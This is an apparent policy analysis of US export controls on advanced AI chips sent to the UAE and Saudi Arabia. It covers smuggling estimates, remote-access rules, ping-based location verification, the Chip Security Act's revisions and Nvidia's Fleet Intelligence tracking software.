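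Losing all 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 in November 2025 would be a serious failure, but it would add much less than smugglers had already moved into China by other routes. If a GB300 counts as about two and a half H100s, the figure ChinaTalk gives for another Blackwell chip, the B200, those chips equal some 87,500 H100-equivalents. That is about 13% of Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Losing everything approved for both companies would add about 26%. It is hard to see how anyone could hide a loss on that scale from even a casual visitor, and the theft of a few racks would barely change China's total.

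The planned sites are much larger. At Humain's rate of about 3 kilowatts per chip, the 1-gigawatt Stargate cluster would hold about 320,000 chips, or 800,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to date. A 5% discrepancy would be 16,000 chips. Counting the chips would still work, but inspectors would need accurate records and much more time.

### Remote access without smuggling

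Critics of the Gulf deals reply that a Chinese company could rent the chips instead of moving them to China. It could train a model in Abu Dhabi over the internet and download the result, and an inspector would still find every chip in place.

BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. On that view, renting a chip to a Chinese customer was not an export, so the July requirement that all end users be on the list probably did not cover such customers. BIS could restrict them through export licence conditions, as it had in the UAE. Just Security's strongest criticism of the July rule is that it removed these limits, because they were part of licences that no longer applied.

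That criticism was sound in July, but the remote access rule of 19 November 2026 closed much of the gap. It requires a licence for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS placed this requirement among its rules on forbidden users and uses, and the July rule does not exempt approved companies from those. The requirement should therefore apply to G42 and Core42, although BIS does not name them. For a little over four months between the two rules, the two companies could apparently have received new chips with no general US limit on renting them to Chinese customers. Just Security warned of this possibility but cited no Chinese customer that had used it.

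The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive, in which case the owner or operator needs the licence. Centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or face restrictions on future exports. BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, either at a single data centre or across several that share their work. BIS calculates this measure by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000, and the threshold is about 750 H100s. Using the earlier conversion, that is 300 Blackwell chips, or about four of the 486 racks. A Gulf operator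 could rent that much to Chinese companies without a licence, but renting thousands of chips to a customer would put the operator well over the limit.

Enforcing the limit is harder than counting racks, because a Chinese company can rent through a reseller or a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS expects data centres to investigate their customers, including for indirect Chinese ownership, but an operator may not look closely at a customer who pays well. BIS now also says that it may downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. A downgrade would take away what the UAE gained in July. To make that threat credible, American officials would need to learn who is using the chips. Proof that the chips are still in Abu Dhabi would not show this, but customer records and logs of computing jobs could help.

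## Checking where a chip is: the CNAS proposals and the Chip Security Act

Counting racks is slow at a very large site, and an inspector learns only what was true on the day of the visit. Some analysts therefore want to supplement inspections with hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the chip) that help to enforce or verify rules about the chip's use. Location verification means any method of confirming where an exported chip is, including both these mechanisms and in-person inspections.

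### What CNAS proposed in 2024

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers made an influential case for building such features into AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips*, which CNAS published in January 2024. A year later Fist co-wrote the CNAS estimate of smuggling. The 2024 proposals relied on two main mechanisms. Under an operating licence, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid digital permit, which the issuer has to keep renewing and can stop renewing if someone diverts the chip. With remote attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about itself, such as which firmware it is running, and an outsider can check the signature.

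Much of the technology already existed. An iPhone's chip blocks unapproved software from running, and Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. Nvidia's H100 can check its own firmware and sign attestations.

Protection against the chip's owner still needed work. Phone security mostly defends the owner against thieves and hackers, whereas a smuggler has physical possession of the chip and can spend months attacking it. Aarne, Fist and Withers wanted firmware that was harder to subvert, safer storage for keys, and hardware that would resist tampering or at least reveal it. The strength of protection needed would depend on the owner. A cloud company that wants more chips next year has a lot to lose if someone catches it tampering, so modest protection could be useful there long before anyone had built protection that would stop a determined state.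 By that reasoning, G42 and Humain are easier cases than a Malaysian shell company.

The three also wanted safeguards against misuse. A government that could shut down foreign customers' chips might abuse that power, and a hacker might gain control of it. They argued that the mechanisms needed no back doors or secret monitoring of users, because a chip could prove only the fact a rule required without exposing its owner's data. The mechanisms would go into export-controlled data-centre chips, not consumer products. Chipmakers that adopted them could get easier access to export markets.

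Congress has so far taken up the milder part of this agenda. The bill it is considering covers a chip's location and would not require a way to disable the chip.

### Timing a signal

The technical method that has drawn the most interest is ping-based location verification, which relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its own secret key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is random, the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so:

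distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers a server in Abu Dhabi in 5 milliseconds is at most 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km away. The Chinese border is roughly 2,400 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 24 milliseconds. Even if a smuggler used radio or satellite links, in which signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, the reply would take about 16. A 5-millisecond reply therefore rules out China comfortably. The south coast of Iran is well within 500 km, so ruling it out would require a faster reply or help from other servers.

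A slow reply alone doesn't prove that a chip has moved, because cables seldom run straight, networks get congested, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server, so if a chip in Abu Dhabi takes 30 milliseconds to answer, the server cannot distinguish it from one in Kashgar. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. A chip that is switched off, or in a data centre with no outside connection, does not answer at all. A single chip that stops answering may be broken, but if thousands stop on the same day and never resume, an inspector should probably visit.

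The method also depends on the key staying secret. A smuggler who extracts it can leave a computer in Abu Dhabi to sign the replies, and the chip in China will appear never to have moved. Without the key, the computer could only relay messages, which wouldn't help because the random number would still have to travel to the chip in China and back. If every chip has its own key, extracting one hides only one chip, though a flaw in the firmware could expose many keys at once.

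The timing also cannot show who is using the chip. A processor in Abu Dhabi responds just as quickly when its customer is in Shanghai, so the test cannot detect remote access.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, concludes that timed signals would be harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to distinguish two data centres in the same city, but China is about 75 times that distance from the Gulf. The method would have less margin for error in Hanoi, which is under 200 km from the Chinese border.

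### What the tests cover

IAPS also judged that a software-only version would be feasible and relatively cheap to implement on chips in the near future. Working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100, according to the CAIS Action Fund, a group that campaigns for the Chip Security Act. Its *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites the prototypes as proof of feasibility but gives no figures for their accuracy or resistance to cheating.

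CSET has published a more detailed comparison, though it is a simulation. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) is an interview about the work with co-author Jacob Feldgoise. He explains that the team first reviewed inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and geolocation. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only in-person inspections and geolocation by timed signals qualified. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating for each what the two methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any scenario.

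The result holds across so many scenarios that it probably doesn't depend on one convenient assumption about cost. But a simulation can't show whether a smuggler could extract a key from a real chip, and the whole method depends on that being infeasible. Feldgoise says timed signals have serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up a warning. He expects location verification to help by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but he thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

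### The Chip Security Act

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that, shortly before the bill appeared, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, wanted rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The second idea is close to the CNAS operating licence. The bill was narrower and dealt mainly with location. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate in May 2025, and eight members from both parties introduced it in the House on 15 May. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led the House group with Foster, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026).

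The sponsors have loosened the text since then. A marked-up draft of the *Chip Security Act* from July 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) extends the first deadline from 180 days to a year. In August, Huizenga drafted a version to attach to that year's defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025), but the attempt failed. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original with the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026.

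| | May 2025 | August 2025 draft | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Permit location verification | Show reliably, as far as practicable, whether a chip has been diverted to a destination of concern |
| Commerce studies stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
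| Commerce then requires the ones it finds suitable | Must, within 2 years | Must, within 2 years | May, within 2 years |

Rehman points out that stronger mechanisms might therefore not be required until four years after enactment, and suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. This suspicion is reasonable but unproven. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga says only that the bill benefited from industry feedback and the administration's technical advice.

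Some of the other changes made the bill less intrusive. The original would have had Commerce study ways to verify what a chip was computing and to alter the functions of illegally obtained chips. The August 2025 draft includes neither. It also states that nothing in it requires Commerce to demand location hardware, a "kill switch" (a means of disabling a chip remotely) or a feature that stops a chip working outside a set area. Commerce could still try to require such features under other powers.

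The new wording on what a mechanism must do suits timed signals rather well, though it looks weaker, because a server in Abu Dhabi can show that a chip is not in China much more easily than it can show which building the chip is in. The March text also requires a report to BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. A slow or missing reply would thus count as a reason to ask questions, and it is too weak as evidence to justify much more.

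### Three ways to comply

The bill would accept three main methods, and Commerce could approve others. The August 2025 draft describes them in most detail:

- Inspectors could make periodic visits to the approved site and count the chips.
- A company with US headquarters, or its subsidiary, could certify that all the chips are accounted for. Commerce would first have to be satisfied that the company keeps continuous and secure control of them.
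- The chips could answer timed signals from a trusted server, using secure software or firmware.

Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise ones, so the owner could prepare for them. The Super Micro case supports this, since prosecutors say the defendants had dummy servers ready for two inspections. But inspection is the only one of the three that works for a foreign company's data centre that is deliberately cut off from the internet.

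Certification costs the least and depends most on trust. Microsoft could certify chips in its own UAE data centres, but G42 and Humain could not certify theirs under the August wording because neither is headquartered in the United States. G42 might qualify if it became an American company, as BIS's July rule envisages.

### Objections, and Nvidia's position

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Technology trade associations have also asked for the methods to be validated at global scale before the law takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund replies that this is a catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. That seems right about scale, but it doesn't address the narrower worry about cheating. Researchers could test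 for that without deploying the system, by trying to extract keys from a few dozen chips.

Nvidia's private view may be more favourable than the SIA's. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* (12 November 2026) that company representatives had said the bill's requirements were technically possible. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster recalled them saying "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster is also a sponsor of the bill. But his account is plausible, since the CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

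Nvidia has been much firmer about kill switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a built-in way to disable a chip would be a permanent flaw for hackers and hostile states to exploit. He did not object to monitoring software that customers choose to run. His argument is strong against operating licences but much weaker against a timed signal, which needs a reply from the chip and no power to stop it. The dispute may well return, because Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 requiring a chip to have a verified licence before it could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

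Reber was writing days after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, on 31 July 2025, to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied there was one. China also had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards domestic chips. Still, the episode shows how the bill could hurt American sellers, because foreign customers can't easily confirm that a chip which reports its position does nothing else. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also asks whether embedded controls would damage trust in American technology.

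Other critics doubt that a chip's location is worth knowing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. That is correct, and it is the main reason the bill could not replace checks on customers. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but the bill would accept periodic checks instead.

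### Nvidia's own tracking software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets customers monitor the health and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026 it said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is open source, which should ease suspicions about hidden functions, and that it monitors more than 100,000 chips. The planned Stargate cluster in Abu Dhabi alone could hold about three times as many chips.

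The software combines data from the servers with signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News reports that, according to Nvidia, the signed attestations the software relies on work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. If so, the software does nothing about the H100s and H200s that make up much of the known smuggling. The Gulf's GB300s are Blackwells and should be able to use it. Nvidia has also said, according to the same report, that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

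Core42 and Humain both rent out computing power, so the requirement may well apply to them. Nvidia has not published a list of the companies covered, a starting date or a penalty for refusing. The requirement is also company policy, so Nvidia can change it at any time. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Nvidia had deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone.

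### Where the bill stands, and the chips already in the Gulf

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. Supporters then tried again to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By July it was due to go into a package of amendments to the Senate version. According to *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website, the package was also to include two other bills, one on AI chip exports to countries such as China and one on pushing US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection to all three bills.

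By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The November turmoil over Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive drew more attention to the chip bills. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures that committee members want in the final package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). As of 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was not law.

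If the bill passes this month, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the main requirement, which applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. GB300s already installed in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, and chips that arrive before the requirement starts, would not need a security mechanism unless their owners re-exported or transferred them. The August 2025 draft would still allow Commerce to verify the location and ownership of chips that have already left the United States, and to keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. Rehman notes that the March text also makes the record optional.

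The requirement would cover later deliveries to the Gulf, including those that need no export licence, because it applies to the chip itself. If the deadline holds, it could cover many of the chips for the larger planned sites, such as Stargate. For G42, it would restore one of the conditions that ended when BIS lifted the licence requirement in July 2026.
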